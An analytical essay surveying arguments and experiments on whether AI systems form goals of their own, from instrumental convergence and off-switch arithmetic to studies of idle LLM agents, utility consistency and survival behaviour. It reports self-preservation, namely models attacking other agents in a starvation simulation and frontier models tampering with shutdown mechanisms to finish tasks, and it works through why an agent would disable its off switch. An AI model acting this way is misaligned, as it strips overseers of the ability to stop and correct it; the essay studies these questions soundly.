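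LeCun proposes social drives in only a few phrases, so Byrnes works out how an engineer might build them into a robot. People watch video from the robot's cameras and rate each frame from 1 to 10 on questions such as whether anyone nearby is feeling joy, is in pain, or is praising the robot. A network learns to predict the ratings, and the engineer then freezes it and puts it in the cost module. The robot could then get almost perfect scores by strapping people to beds and keeping them on heroin, so that they thanked it all day. Byrnes guesses that some failure of this general kind is fairly likely, though not necessarily this one.

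The frozen network learned from ordinary scenes, so it may misjudge strange ones. Suppose it wrongly gives one possible scene in a million an excellent score. A robot that moved at random might never meet that scene, but a planner that compares millions of possibilities is likely to choose it because of its score. In one of Byrnes's examples, the robot edits films of happy people and discovers odd textures that the network scores higher than any real person. The critic can make similar mistakes about unfamiliar plans.

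This is a strong objection to the claim that the design is safe. Fixing the intrinsic cost keeps what it measures constant, but it could still measure the wrong thing. LeCun is right that writing an objective is easier and more robust than writing a behaviour, because the system can adapt when conditions change. But a system that adapts well will also find new ways to pursue a badly written objective. The weights are another weak point, because LeCun lets a separate module adjust them during use, and a safety term with a weight of zero has no effect even if its code can't be changed.

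A solution probably exists, since many people have evolved drives towards kindness, and Byrnes is trying to find out how these drives work. But they evolved through selection over countless generations, and even small simulations of evolution produced rewards that a designer would not have guessed, such as an attraction to harmful pits. *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form*, a reply to Byrnes, suggests changes to LeCun's design that might solve the problem.

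### Goals that follow from other goals

Byrnes relies on the idea of instrumental convergence. *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a March 2008 lecture by the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro, illustrates it with a robot whose only goal is to play chess. The robot would resist shutdown, because a robot that is off plays no chess. It would also try to get more computing power, copy itself and improve its algorithms, and it would protect its goal from change, because a robot without that goal would play less chess. Nobody has to give the robot these further goals, and it doesn't need an instinct for any of them.

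Nick Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) separates two claims that people often confuse. The first, the *orthogonality thesis*, is that a system's level of intelligence puts almost no limit, in principle, on what its final goal can be. A brilliant machine might want only to count the grains of sand on Boracay. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit of a man who cares about all his future pains except those that will fall on a Tuesday. This preference is bizarre and perhaps irrational, but the man could still be an excellent planner.

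Drexler accepts that intelligence does not determine which goal a system has, and LeCun and Zador say something very similar, so the two sides do not disagree about it. This leaves open whether an intelligent system must have any goal.

Bostrom's second claim is that some instrumental goals would help with a wide range of final goals, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He avoids Omohundro's word "drives" because it suggests an inner urge. He notes that paying taxes helps people with many of their aims, but few feel a drive to fill in a tax return. He adds that a program might not need any particular copy of itself to survive, provided that something continued to pursue its goal. The lack of a lasting self, which Drexler emphasises, would therefore not be enough to prevent instrumental convergence.

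There are exceptions. *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro, 2016) mentions "perverse" goals, such as turning oneself off. An agent might also change its own goals for strategic reasons. If it came to value revenge for its own sake, and could prove this to its rivals, they might leave it alone.

*Investigating the Role of Agency in AI X-Risk* follows the philosopher Dmitri Gallow in distinguishing the argument's first step, that power is useful for many goals, from its second, that superintelligent agents will pursue what is useful. The second does not follow from the first. A map of Rome is useful for getting around Rome, but a person with no plans to go there has no reason to buy one.

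### The arithmetic of an off switch

A simple example shows what the second step requires. Suppose a system will complete its task with probability 0.9 if it keeps running, but there is a 0.2 chance that someone will switch it off first. If it leaves the switch alone, its chance of success is:

0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72

If the system can disable the switch without effort, its chance of success rises to 0.9. A system that ranks its options only by the probability of success will therefore disable the switch, even if it does not fear shutdown or value its own existence. The same system would leave the switch alone if disabling it took so much effort that the chance of success fell below 0.72.

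But a system that has no such ranking has no reason to act on the numbers. A language model could work out that 0.9 is more than 0.72 and report this correctly without acting on it, just as a rat can know where the food is and stay put if it isn't hungry. This is Drexler's main objection to unconditional claims about instrumental convergence. Bostrom's argument applies to systems that act on final goals, and being able to reason about goals is not enough to make a system one of these.

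The conclusion can also fail for a system that does act on a ranking, if the ranking gives some value to stopping when asked. Let a completed task be worth 1, a failed one 0, and an interruption v:

| Value of an interruption (v) | Leave the switch alone | Disable it | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.72 | 0.90 | Disable it |
| 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.90 | Disable it |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.90 | Either |
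| 1 | 0.92 | 0.90 | Leave it alone |

The figures in the second column are 0.72 + 0.2v, where v is the value of an interruption. The system has a reason to leave the switch alone only if v is at least 0.9, the value of carrying on. If v is 1, the system does best by provoking an interruption, because a certain shutdown is worth 1 and carrying on is worth only 0.9. If v is exactly 0.9, the system has no reason to disable the switch or to provoke an interruption. But if v stays at 0.9 while the task becomes easier and the chance of success rises to 0.95, disabling the switch is again the better choice.

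A designer could instead forbid the system from interfering with the switch and let it choose the best remaining option. It would then accept its 0.72. This avoids the balancing problem, but someone has to define interference. A rule against touching the switch might not cover persuading the operator to go home.

The system also has to be able to represent its off switch. In 2018, Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* objected that a program's goal has no meaning outside the space of options it searches. This is right about AlphaZero, because the chess positions it searches do not represent its power cable. The objection is less reassuring for an agent that can execute commands on the computer it runs on, because its options may include stopping a shutdown program.

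### Does training for success produce wanting?

Even if instrumental convergence requires a system that ranks outcomes and acts on the ranking, training might produce such systems without anyone intending it. Omohundro gave an early argument for this. Suppose a system prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis. It could travel in circles for ever, spending fuel on each trip, or a rival could charge it a fee for every move. Competition tends to remove such inconsistencies, and a system able to modify itself would have a reason to remove them in advance. A fully consistent system would behave as if it were maximising a single measure of value.

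This is a good reason to expect a system with preferences to make them consistent, but it does not explain where the preferences come from. A system that has no preference against wasting fuel loses nothing by its own standards when it travels in circles. Consistent preferences also need not be about finishing tasks, because a system could consistently prefer to follow its operator's instructions, including an instruction to stop.

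Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation in California, make a more direct argument in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that training that rewards success at hard tasks strengthens whatever leads to success, including the persistent pursuit of an outcome, which helps with many tasks. They call this behaviour "wanting", whether or not the system feels anything. A chess program that defends its king against every attack can beat its opponent just by behaving as if it wants to win.

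Suppose a task contains 20 obstacles, and the usual method gets past each one 70 per cent of the time. A system that gives up when its method fails will finish 0.7²⁰ of its attempts, or about 1 in 1,250. A system that tries a second, equally good method whenever the first fails gets past each obstacle with probability 1 − 0.3² = 0.91, and finishes 0.91²⁰ of its attempts, or about 15 per cent. With a third method, it finishes about 58 per cent. The system with two methods would earn a reward about 190 times as often as the one that gives up, so training would strongly favour trying another method after a failure, which is the behaviour the blocked-route test is meant to detect.

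*Agency in Humans and AI* (2026) calls agency a core element of how AI systems can become more intelligent. In nature, intelligence developed in organisms that benefited from acting on their surroundings. Agency also creates risks, because a system that solves problems has to choose and carry out sub-goals that its user never specified.

The argument is convincing about persistence. It is hard to see how a system could finish long tasks in a world full of faults and surprises without being good at getting round them. But it doesn't follow that the system will treat its operator's request to stop as one more obstacle. If nobody interrupts the system in training, it earns the same reward whether its goal is "finish the task" or "finish the task unless someone tells you to stop". The same problem arose with the coin that always lay at the end of the level, where the reward could not determine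 which of two goals the agent learned. Developers can include interruptions in training and reward the system for accepting them, which should help, as placing the coin at random did. How far that training carries over to new kinds of interruption is an empirical question.

### Goals that end with the task

Drexler also replies that a system can pursue a goal vigorously and drop it when the task is over. Rewards change a system's settings during training, but they do not become something it wants more of. A program trained to win a game is not trained to want to play often, or at all. He thinks the same is true of larger projects. One system can draw up plans, people can choose between them, other systems can carry out limited parts of the chosen plan, and a fourth group can check the results. None of them would need a goal that covers the whole project.

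A goal that ends with the task would rule out much of what Omohundro feared. An agent whose goal ends when it hands in a report has little reason to gather resources for next year or to stop anyone from retraining it afterwards. But shutting it down before it finishes would still prevent it from achieving that goal, so even a one-hour task can give a system a reason to resist shutdown until the task is done.

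That reason also gets stronger as the task gets longer. If there is a 1 per cent chance each hour that someone will stop the system, it will get through a ten-hour task uninterrupted about 90 per cent of the time, but a 500-hour task less than 1 per cent of the time. One reader replied to Boudry's essay that the length of task agents can handle doubles about every seven months, and that agents with coherent long-term goals will probably follow. At that rate, agents would go from tasks that take a skilled person a day to tasks that take a working year in about eight doublings, or under five years. A user who tells an agent to run a business for a year has given it a year-long goal, whatever its training selected for.

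Drexler also argues that the burden of proof is unequal. Anyone who claims that intelligence is inherently dangerous must show that every sufficiently capable system develops dangerous goals of its own, while he needs only one workable design that does not. He is logically right, and this defeats the claim that intelligence always brings its own goals. But predicting what will happen requires looking at the systems companies build. If a single agent that runs for months is cheaper than a set of limited systems with people making the decisions, many companies will choose the agent.

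### What each side predicts

The two views lead to different expectations about real systems:

| Situation | If goals have to be put in | If training for success produces them |
|---|---|---|
| The system has no task | It does nothing, or follows cues in its surroundings | It may pursue an outcome left over from training |
| Someone changes its role | Its goal changes too | Some outcomes stay the same |
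| Shutdown would stop it from finishing | It usually complies | It often resists |
| Shutdown would not affect any goal | It usually complies | It complies |
| Its training tasks become longer and harder | It becomes more skilled | It becomes more skilled and resists more |

A single case of a system resisting shutdown would not show whether it was reasoning instrumentally or imitating people. Drexler expects language models to imitate people sometimes, and people in stories often fight for their lives. An experimenter could separate the two explanations by keeping the story the same and changing only whether shutdown would prevent the system from finishing its task. If resistance disappeared when shutdown no longer affected the task, that would favour instrumental reasoning, whereas if it depended mainly on how much the scene resembled a thriller, that would favour imitation. Researchers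 have begun to run experiments on language models that bear on both explanations.

Yudkowsky and Soares do not think good behaviour today is much evidence about more capable systems. Soares told the podcast Clearer Thinking that an AI which mostly does what people want during training may not do so at all once it is smarter, and compared this to human evolution. Evolution selected people for leaving offspring, but once people could make contraceptives, many chose to have fewer children. The comparison shows that what a process selected for and what its products pursue can diverge when their abilities change. It also makes the forecast hard to test, because a model's helpfulness today is little evidence against it.

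The claim about training is easier to test. Researchers could take one base model and train some copies on tasks of a few steps and others on tasks of several hundred, keeping the total amount of training and the instructions about accepting shutdown the same. They could then give all the copies the same new task and try to stop them halfway. If training on long tasks makes a model want to stay in operation, the copies trained on long tasks should interfere with the shutdown more often, and should find other ways to do so when their first is blocked. Alparslan and colleagues found that signs of instrumental goals faded later in training, which does not fit a steady increase, but they studied only one model, trained by RLVR.

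## What language models do and prefer when given no goal

If training leaves a system with goals of its own, those goals should show when it has no task. Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, told six leading models that they had no task and could do what they wanted, then recorded what they did.

### Eighteen runs without a task

The models were Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4.1 from Anthropic, GPT-5 and o3 from OpenAI, Grok 4 from xAI and Gemini 2.5 Pro from Google. Each had three runs of ten cycles. Whenever a model finished a response, a program restarted it with its earlier text and gave it that response as a note to itself. The model could save notes for later cycles and message a human operator, who usually wrote only in reply. It could not run code or act on anything outside the experiment.

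In seven runs the models built projects, in four they experimented on themselves, and in seven they turned to philosophy about their own nature:

| Model | Projects | Experiments on itself | Philosophy about itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Grok 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

In one o3 run, the agent spent the first two cycles deciding to build a knowledge base and settling on ant colonies. Ants find short routes by leaving scent on paths that lead to food, and some route-finding algorithms copy this. By the fifth cycle, the agent had designed a variant in which simulated ants also leave a repellent scent on bad routes. It then used a toy network with two routes to work out when the method would be stable, planned an experiment and wrote a program for it. In the last cycle,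 it stepped through the program in writing, found four bugs, including a possible division by zero, and planned to fix them.

The Claude Opus agents wrote about themselves. One first described itself as "simultaneously the experiment and the experimenter", then discussed the Ship of Theseus, Gödel's theorems and theories of consciousness. A Gemini agent incorrectly predicted its own first action in the next cycle.

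### What the set-up supplied

These goals were not entirely spontaneous, because the prompt told each model that it was an agent "designed for continuous exploration" and that "you must proactively choose what to explore". The models had to find something to explore and were free to choose only the subject. Nobody had mentioned ants, for example, but the o3 agent worked on them for most of the run. The models also could not decline the task. An agent that replied that it had nothing to do would have started again, up to nine more times.

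The notes also made it easier to stay with a subject. If an agent ends a cycle by writing that it should derive the equations next, the next cycle begins with something close to an instruction. The prompt may also have suggested philosophical subjects, because it described the agent's cycles, memory and freedom. Sometimes the operator influenced the choice more directly. When one Gemini agent asked about its purpose, the operator answered that the aim was to see what emerges when an agent can investigate whatever interests it. The agent then chose emergence as its first topic.

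These models had also been through post-training, which rewards finished work. That could explain why all six runs of GPT-5 and o3 produced projects, and Szeider suggests that both models have a strong bias towards completing tasks. He thinks training on human text is the most plausible explanation for the results as a whole. He kept the temperature, which controls how random each word choice is, at 0.2 or below, so three runs of the same model from the same prompt should resemble each other anyway. This makes their agreement weaker evidence of a stable character.

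To find out how much of the behaviour came from the models, an experimenter would have to change one part of the set-up at a time. With the same models, the experimenter could remove the mention of exploration from the prompt, add a way to stop, take away the notes, or have the operator never reply. Testing base models would help separate the effects of text prediction from those of post-training.

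Kozachek and Srivastava (2026) include two of these controls in *Read and Ignore*, though in a different setting. They gave ten models access to folders of records from imaginary public services, such as a hospital's staffing tables or a city's budget proposals. Some prompts were as bare as "Do what you want." or "You have no assigned task." Each model could take up to 50 turns and could end the run at any time.

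In 1,800 runs without a set task, the models read the records in 97 per cent of runs but produced a document or set themselves a task in only 19 per cent. In 80 per cent of runs they wrote no file and continued until they ran out of turns or time, often rereading the same files. When the prompt asked for a short summary of the files, they produced something 86 per cent of the time. In about a third of the runs without a task, the model wrote that it needed an instruction, although it had no way to ask for one.

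The ten models varied widely in how often they produced something without a task. Gemma 3 12B never did, while Apertus 8B did in 90 per cent of runs, though most of what it produced was filler. Claude Sonnet 4, which also took part in Szeider's experiment, produced something in 32 per cent of runs, and typically read every file once, wrote one summary and stopped. These results don't directly contradict Szeider's, because Kozachek and Srivastava did not count philosophical reflection as a product, so much of the philosophising in Szeider's experiment would have counted as idleness here. But they do suggest that most models don't default to a long project when they have no task.

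More capable models may be less idle. In *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026), Wang, Lobanova and colleagues gave 20 models, up to GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, "free time" with a computer and web search. The more capable models used more turns and made more tool calls. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to draw mathematical patterns, while GPT-5.4 read astronomy news. When the same 20 models could only write, 84 per cent of their essays had a contemplative tone, and the most common themes were memory and attention. What the models did therefore depended heavily on the tools available. This is easier to explain if they were responding to cues in their surroundings than if each was pursuing a single outcome. The phrase "free time" is also a cue, since people who write about their free time usually describe doing something.

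### Reports of inner states

Some of Szeider's agents described drives. The Gemini agent whose prediction failed wrote that it had "felt a strong internal pull" to read its notes first. In a later paper, *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026), Szeider tested how far to trust such statements. Four models had to submit data to a system that rejected every attempt, each time for a new reason. With each action, each model rated how unpleasant its state was, from 1 to 7.

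The models could also use a tool described as clearing accumulated strain and returning them to a neutral state. The tool did nothing, and no model completed the task, yet the models lowered their ratings by an average of 1.17 points after using the tool. Claude Opus 4.5 lowered its rating by 1.48 points after using this tool but didn't lower it after using one that only reported the system's status. The soothing description produced the drop even when the tool's reply was neutral. In two of the four models, the effect persisted despite an instruction to ignore such language and report only on progress with the task.

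In his lecture *What Do LLMs Do When Left Alone?* (2026), Szeider says that either the reports were inaccurate, or the description changed something inside the model and the reports were accurate, as when a placebo relieves pain. He argues that the ratings are unreliable evidence about the task in both cases. The same caution applies to the Gemini agent's "pull". The agent may have written the sentence because it suited a story about self-discovery, and reading its notes is a sensible first action for any agent that has just restarted.

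Training can also easily change the goals that models state. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) asked models what they would pursue if nobody controlled them. Models misaligned by further training on bad trivia answers named aims such as world domination and chaos. A model's answer may tell us something about its training, but an experimenter would have to let the model act to find out whether it pursues the aim it named.

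### Agents that choose their own tasks

Szeider's agents were free to set tasks, whereas Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool (2025), in *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*, required their agent to set them. They gave Qwen3-4B, a small model, tools for reading and writing files and a memory file that lasted between runs. If no user supplied a task, the agent had to propose one, solve it and save a summary.

The agent solved its own tasks very well but chose them poorly. Over several runs, it wrote a calculator, a password generator, a leap-year checker, a temperature converter and several programs that checked for square numbers. These are common exercises in programming courses, and the researchers think they came from the training data. If the agent did not record that it had finished a task, it often proposed the same one again. It explored its files only when the prompt encouraged curiosity, and then it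 often got stuck rereading the same ones. A user could steer it towards newer tasks, but the effect soon disappeared because it did not save the advice.

Nachkov and colleagues note that the model had probably never been trained to generate tasks, and they see no reason it could not learn to. Their results apply to a small model in 2025, and larger ones may choose better tasks. But the experiment shows that a model can learn to solve tasks well without gaining much skill at choosing them.

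*Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) compared how 175 people and five models chose goals in a potion-brewing game. In each of 144 rounds, a player chose one of six potions to brew, picked two or four ingredients in order, and learned whether the recipe was right. A surprise test then covered all six potions. Nobody received extra pay for learning the recipes, so a player could spend the whole game brewing the same potion.

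People got 40 per cent of their recipes right during the game and 64 per cent in the test. GPT-5 and Qwen3 32B got more right during the game but fewer in the test, because they tended to find one recipe that worked and repeat it. The researchers measured how widely players spread their choices by entropy:

entropy = −Σ p log p

Here p is the share of choices that went to one potion, Σ sums over the six potions, and log is the natural logarithm. Choosing all six equally often gives the maximum of 1.79, and people averaged 1.67. A player who made one potion 90 per cent of the time and split the rest equally among the other five would score 0.49. Most models scored lower than people, and most favoured whichever potion came first in the list, even though list position has nothing to do with what a potion offers.

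Gemini 2.5 Pro was a partial exception. It repeated potions and chose easy ones about as often as people did, and it scored almost perfectly on the recipes in the test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did badly throughout, but improved when the researchers replaced the potions with acrobatic moves. Runs of the same model were much more alike than people were. Asking models to reason step by step raised their success during the game but changed GPT-5's choice of goals very little. Asking them to act like the human participants did not help much either.

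Molinaro and colleagues describe the repetition as exploiting known solutions for positive feedback, even though nothing in the game rewarded it. Training for correct answers may have left the models with a general tendency to seek success. Or they may have reasonably interpreted the game as being about brewing as many potions as possible. To test this, an experimenter could tell them at the start that every recipe will matter later. If GPT-5 then explored all six potions, its earlier repetition probably came from how it interpreted the task.

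### How choices become utilities

Researchers can offer a model two outcomes and ask which it prefers, instead of asking it to invent a goal. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues did this in *Utility Engineering* (2025) with 23 models and 500 outcomes, ranging from "You receive a pet parrot" to AI systems gaining the right to own property. The model had to answer A or B. The researchers asked each question with the outcomes in both orders, so a model that always answered A would count as indifferent.

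They then looked for a *utility* for each outcome, a number that is higher the more the model favours it. Because models sometimes change their answers, each utility is a bell curve with a mean μ and a spread σ. The probability that the model chooses x over y is:

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) ÷ √(σ(x)² + σ(y)²))

Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. Suppose the parrot has a mean of 1.1 and a spread of 0.6, while a kayak has a mean of 0.5 and a spread of 0.8. The difference between the means is 0.6, and the combined spread is √(0.36 + 0.64) = 1. Φ(0.6) is about 0.73, so the model should choose the parrot about 73 per cent of the time.

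The researchers found the means and spreads that best fitted the recorded choices. These values also predict choices between pairs that the model has not yet compared. If a bicycle has a mean of −0.4 and a spread of 0.6, the model should choose the parrot over it about 96 per cent of the time. No set of utilities could fit circular preferences, like those between Memphis, New York and Chicago in Omohundro's example.

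Utilities predicted the choices of larger models more accurately than those of smaller ones. Cyclic preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, became rarer with scale. They occurred in less than 1 per cent of trios of options in the largest models, compared with the 25 per cent expected from coin tosses. Larger models also valued some situations for what was likely to follow from them, much as an agent would value an instrumental goal. This effect disappeared when the probabilities were unrealistic, so it seems to have depended on the models' knowledge of cause and effect.

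The models had some preferences that probably no developer wanted. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, though it might deny this if asked directly. The utilities of larger models were also more similar to each other, which Mazeika and colleagues suspect is because their training text overlaps. These results are good evidence that training can produce consistent preferences that nobody chose. The researchers go further and call the preferences value systems.

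### Changing an option step by step

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) object in *Incoherent Values?* that utilities are easy to fit to a fixed list of choices. If a model really values something, it should also respond sensibly when an option offers more of it. They took statements from Mazeika and colleagues' list and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most desirable, then compared every version with 30 fixed statements.

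For example, seven versions of an offer might range from a generator that barely works to an excellent one. If the fixed alternative is a kayak, better generators should win at least as often as worse ones. If the seven versions win 10, 20, 35, 50, 48, 75 and 90 per cent of the time, the sequence fails because the fifth generator is better than the fourth but wins slightly less often. Each model produced 3,000 sequences from 100 sets of statements.

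On average, only 59.5 per cent of them never went down. The score did not rise reliably with capability. Llama 3.1 8B, a small and much older model, kept 60 per cent in order, slightly more than GPT-5.4 did with reasoning. Letting a model reason before it answered helped in most of the direct comparisons, though not in all:

| Model | In order without reasoning | In order with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
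| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5% | 70.7% |

Ambiguous wording doesn't explain the failures well, because when the models compared two versions of the same statement directly, they chose the more desirable one 97 per cent of the time. They could tell which generator was better, but they did not always use this knowledge when comparing generators with kayaks.

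### Why both results can hold

The two studies measure different kinds of consistency. A sequence of seven versions has six steps, and it fails if there is a drop at any of them. If each step independently went the right way 92 per cent of the time, only about 61 per cent of sequences (0.92⁶) would pass. A model could therefore get most steps right and still have roughly the average score.

A drop also doesn't have to create a cycle. If the model chooses one generator over the kayak 90 per cent of the time and a better generator over it 85 per cent of the time, the sequence fails, even though the model usually prefers either generator to the kayak. Mazeika and colleagues checked randomly chosen trios of outcomes, many of which would have been far apart in utility. Ajayi and colleagues compared neighbouring versions of one outcome, where small inconsistencies are most likely to show. A model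 may therefore have consistent preferences between very different outcomes but inconsistent ones between similar outcomes.

The stricter score also has a weakness, because a flat sequence passes. A model that always chose the kayak, whatever the quality of the generator, would get a perfect score. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, but its average win rates changed very little from the worst versions to the best. The only base model in the study scored 10 per cent, yet its win rates followed a rising trend very closely, so many of its failures must have been small dips. The models' ranking on this score is therefore less informative than the finding that most of them had disordered preferences to some degree.

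Ajayi and colleagues did find the broad pattern that Mazeika and colleagues' account requires. The desirability of a version helped to predict choices the researchers had held back in about 95 per cent of cases. Together, the studies suggest that models have a rough ranking of outcomes that extends to new ones, but that fine distinctions depend on the alternative offered.

The disagreement about scale is harder to settle. Developers often train small models on the output of larger ones, so a small model may inherit consistency it would not have developed by itself. Wang and colleagues, who made models carry out the tasks they chose, again found fewer preference cycles in more capable models when the models chose between questions to answer. For occupational tasks, however, the trend became weak and statistically insignificant once they excluded models that strongly favoured the option listed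 first or the one listed second. Some of the growth in consistency may therefore come from weaker models choosing by position rather than from stronger models acquiring values.

### From a consistent choice to a goal

A model's choice is closer to action when the model has to carry it out. In one of Wang and colleagues' experiments, models chose between a shorter and a longer version of the same task, such as converting 40 or 80 temperatures, and then did the version they chose. Many models, especially the more capable ones, chose the short version more often when the work was tedious than when it was creative. They also avoided questions whose honest answer the user would not want to hear.

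Wang and colleagues argue that many of these preferences are hard to explain by training objectives, since developers want models to do tedious work. But the researchers did not test base models, and the preference for avoiding tedious work could come from the text that models learn to predict, which is full of people complaining about such work. The preference is also not yet a goal, because the experimenters offered the shorter list and the model only had to accept it. By the blocked-route test, a model that wanted to avoid tedium would look for another way to avoid the work when the shorter list was not available.

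Some evidence suggests that preferences guide behaviour only loosely. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting a model would save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest utility just over 60 per cent of the time. That is far better than chance when there are many paintings, but the model only had to name a painting. Wang and colleagues report that Zhou and Ackerman tried in 2026 to make models work harder by appealing to their preferences and found no reliable effect.

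Researchers can measure action more directly when they know what the agent is supposed to achieve. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, gave GPT-OSS-20B a text map of a small maze and asked it to reach a marked square, one step at a time. They measured the share of its moves that lay on a shortest route. This share fell as mazes grew larger and had more walls, which could equally reflect a weaker goal or a lack of skill.

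To separate the two, they trained small networks to reconstruct, from the model's internal activity, where the model placed itself and the target. These internal maps were rough, and the model's moves were broadly consistent with them, so a step that is wrong in the real maze can be a reasonable step towards the target on the model's map. Rotating or mirroring the maze made no significant difference, so the model was not just following a habit such as moving right.

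When a locked door blocked the way, the model pursued the key as an instrumental goal and reached the target in every run. When the researchers removed the door, the model still picked up the useless key in 17 per cent of runs, and three-quarters of its mistaken moves took it closer to the key. When a maze had two equally short routes and a useless key lay on one of them, the model picked up the key 67 per cent of the time. The prompt explained what keys do, and keys usually matter in stories and games, so the word itself may have attracted the model, though an observer who saw only these runs might conclude that it wanted keys.

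The maze experiment shows that a language model can pursue an outcome through several steps, but the researchers supplied the outcome. The preference experiments identify outcomes that models prefer without being told to, but they hardly test whether a model will pursue them. An experimenter could combine the two by finding an outcome that a model consistently prefers, then giving the model an unrelated job during which it could bring about that outcome, but only by doing the job somewhat worse. The prompt would not mention the outcome, and the experimenter would sometimes block the easiest way to reach it. If the model found another way, and did so in several different roles, the preference would be guiding its actions, and the condition for instrumental convergence would begin to apply. If it just finished the job, its consistent answers would show only how it compares outcomes when asked.

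## Survival behaviour in language models and what causes it

Instrumental convergence predicts self-preservation more directly than any other behaviour, so several teams have looked for it in language models. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) had models control agents that could starve in a simulated world, without giving the models a goal of surviving.

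### Starving agents in a grid world

The world is a grid of 30 by 30 cells. Moving uses 2 units of an agent's energy, and staying put uses 1. Stepping onto a food cell adds 50 units, and an agent dies when its energy runs out. At each step the model reads a list of what is nearby, writes out its reasoning and picks an action. An agent can also send messages, give energy away, use 150 units to reproduce, or kill another agent and take its energy.

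When food was plentiful, language-model agents gathered it, and a population of GPT-4o-mini agents grew exponentially although nobody had asked them to reproduce. Bejjani and colleagues' simulated creatures also ate and bred without instructions, but only after those that did not had died out. The language-model agents ate and bred without any selection inside the simulation, so the cause must have been in the model or the prompt.

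The researchers then placed two agents side by side with 20 units each and no food anywhere. An agent that stood still could last about 20 steps, and killing its neighbour could at best double that. The percentages of trials with an attack or a gift of energy were:

| Model | Attacked | Attacked when told it was a game | Shared energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.3 | 16.7 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50 | 50 | 0 |
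| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0 | 0 | 83.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 0 | 16.7 |
| GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-4o-mini | 0 | 0 | 0 |

(The last column is for the ordinary prompt. The paper's prose describes the change in Gemini 2.5 Flash the other way round from its table.)

The game version added one sentence, "You are a player in a simulation game." Masumori and Ikegami suggest that GPT-4o attacked less because a game did not threaten its survival, and that its earlier attacks may have reflected a genuine survival instinct. But the rules had not changed, and an agent without energy still died. Because one sentence mostly stopped the attacks, GPT-4o's behaviour looks more like playing a role set by the prompt, much as the opening of a thriller can make a base model write about a determined burglar. Gemini 2.5 Pro, however, attacked just as often with the added sentence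 as without it.

The samples were also tiny. Every percentage is a multiple of one sixth, which suggests about six trials per figure. If so, GPT-4o attacked in five of six trials with the ordinary prompt and one of six with the game prompt. Even if the extra sentence had no effect, six attacks would split at least that unevenly between the two prompts about 8 per cent of the time by chance.

In another experiment, the prompt told the agent to collect treasure to the north within 20 steps. When the route was safe, seven of the eight models complied every time. The researchers then put poison across the route and warned the agent that stepping on it would soon be fatal. Compliance fell from 100 to 33 per cent for GPT-4o, GPT-4.1-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, while GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro still complied every time.

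Masumori and Ikegami conclude that self-preservation can override an assigned task. But an agent that cares only about the treasure would also have reason to turn back, because it can't collect the treasure if the poison kills it first. The three models that always entered the poison advanced about half as far as they did on safe ground, so their agents apparently died on the way. A fairer test would use poison that acts slowly enough for the agent to finish the task before dying. An agent that still refused to enter would be putting its survival above the task.

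The prompt also supplied cues. It told agents that they could die and could "attack and kill" others, and it asked for their "thoughts and feelings" at every step. In preliminary runs, replacing "kill" with milder words made little difference, but the prompt still told agents that they could die.

### Shutdown and unfinished tasks

In *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026) ran more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models. Several, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes interfered with a shutdown mechanism to finish a simple task. Some did so in up to 97 per cent of trials, even when explicitly told not to.

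Researchers at Google DeepMind examined Gemini 2.5 Pro in a similar set-up and found that unclear instructions explained its behaviour more simply than a wish to survive. The model had been told to solve some maths problems and to allow a shutdown, but not which took priority. When the researchers told it that allowing the shutdown took priority over everything else, it complied in all 1,000 trials. It also complied in all 1,000 when they added that a newer model would replace it, and when the shutdown came only after it had finished the problems.

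The two teams agree that the resistance is linked to an unfinished task and that it depends strongly on how the instructions are worded. They differ on whether clear instructions are enough to prevent it. Schlatter and colleagues' clearer wording reduced resistance but did not eliminate it, and the DeepMind team found that this wording worked less well than their own.

A model that resists shutdown only because it could not then finish its task does not have survival as a final goal. Instrumental convergence predicts this kind of resistance, as in Omohundro's example of a chess-playing robot that resists shutdown without fearing it. The DeepMind result is therefore evidence against a survival instinct, but not against survival as an instrumental goal. It also suggests that this goal was weak, because it gave way once the user said which of the two orders took priority.

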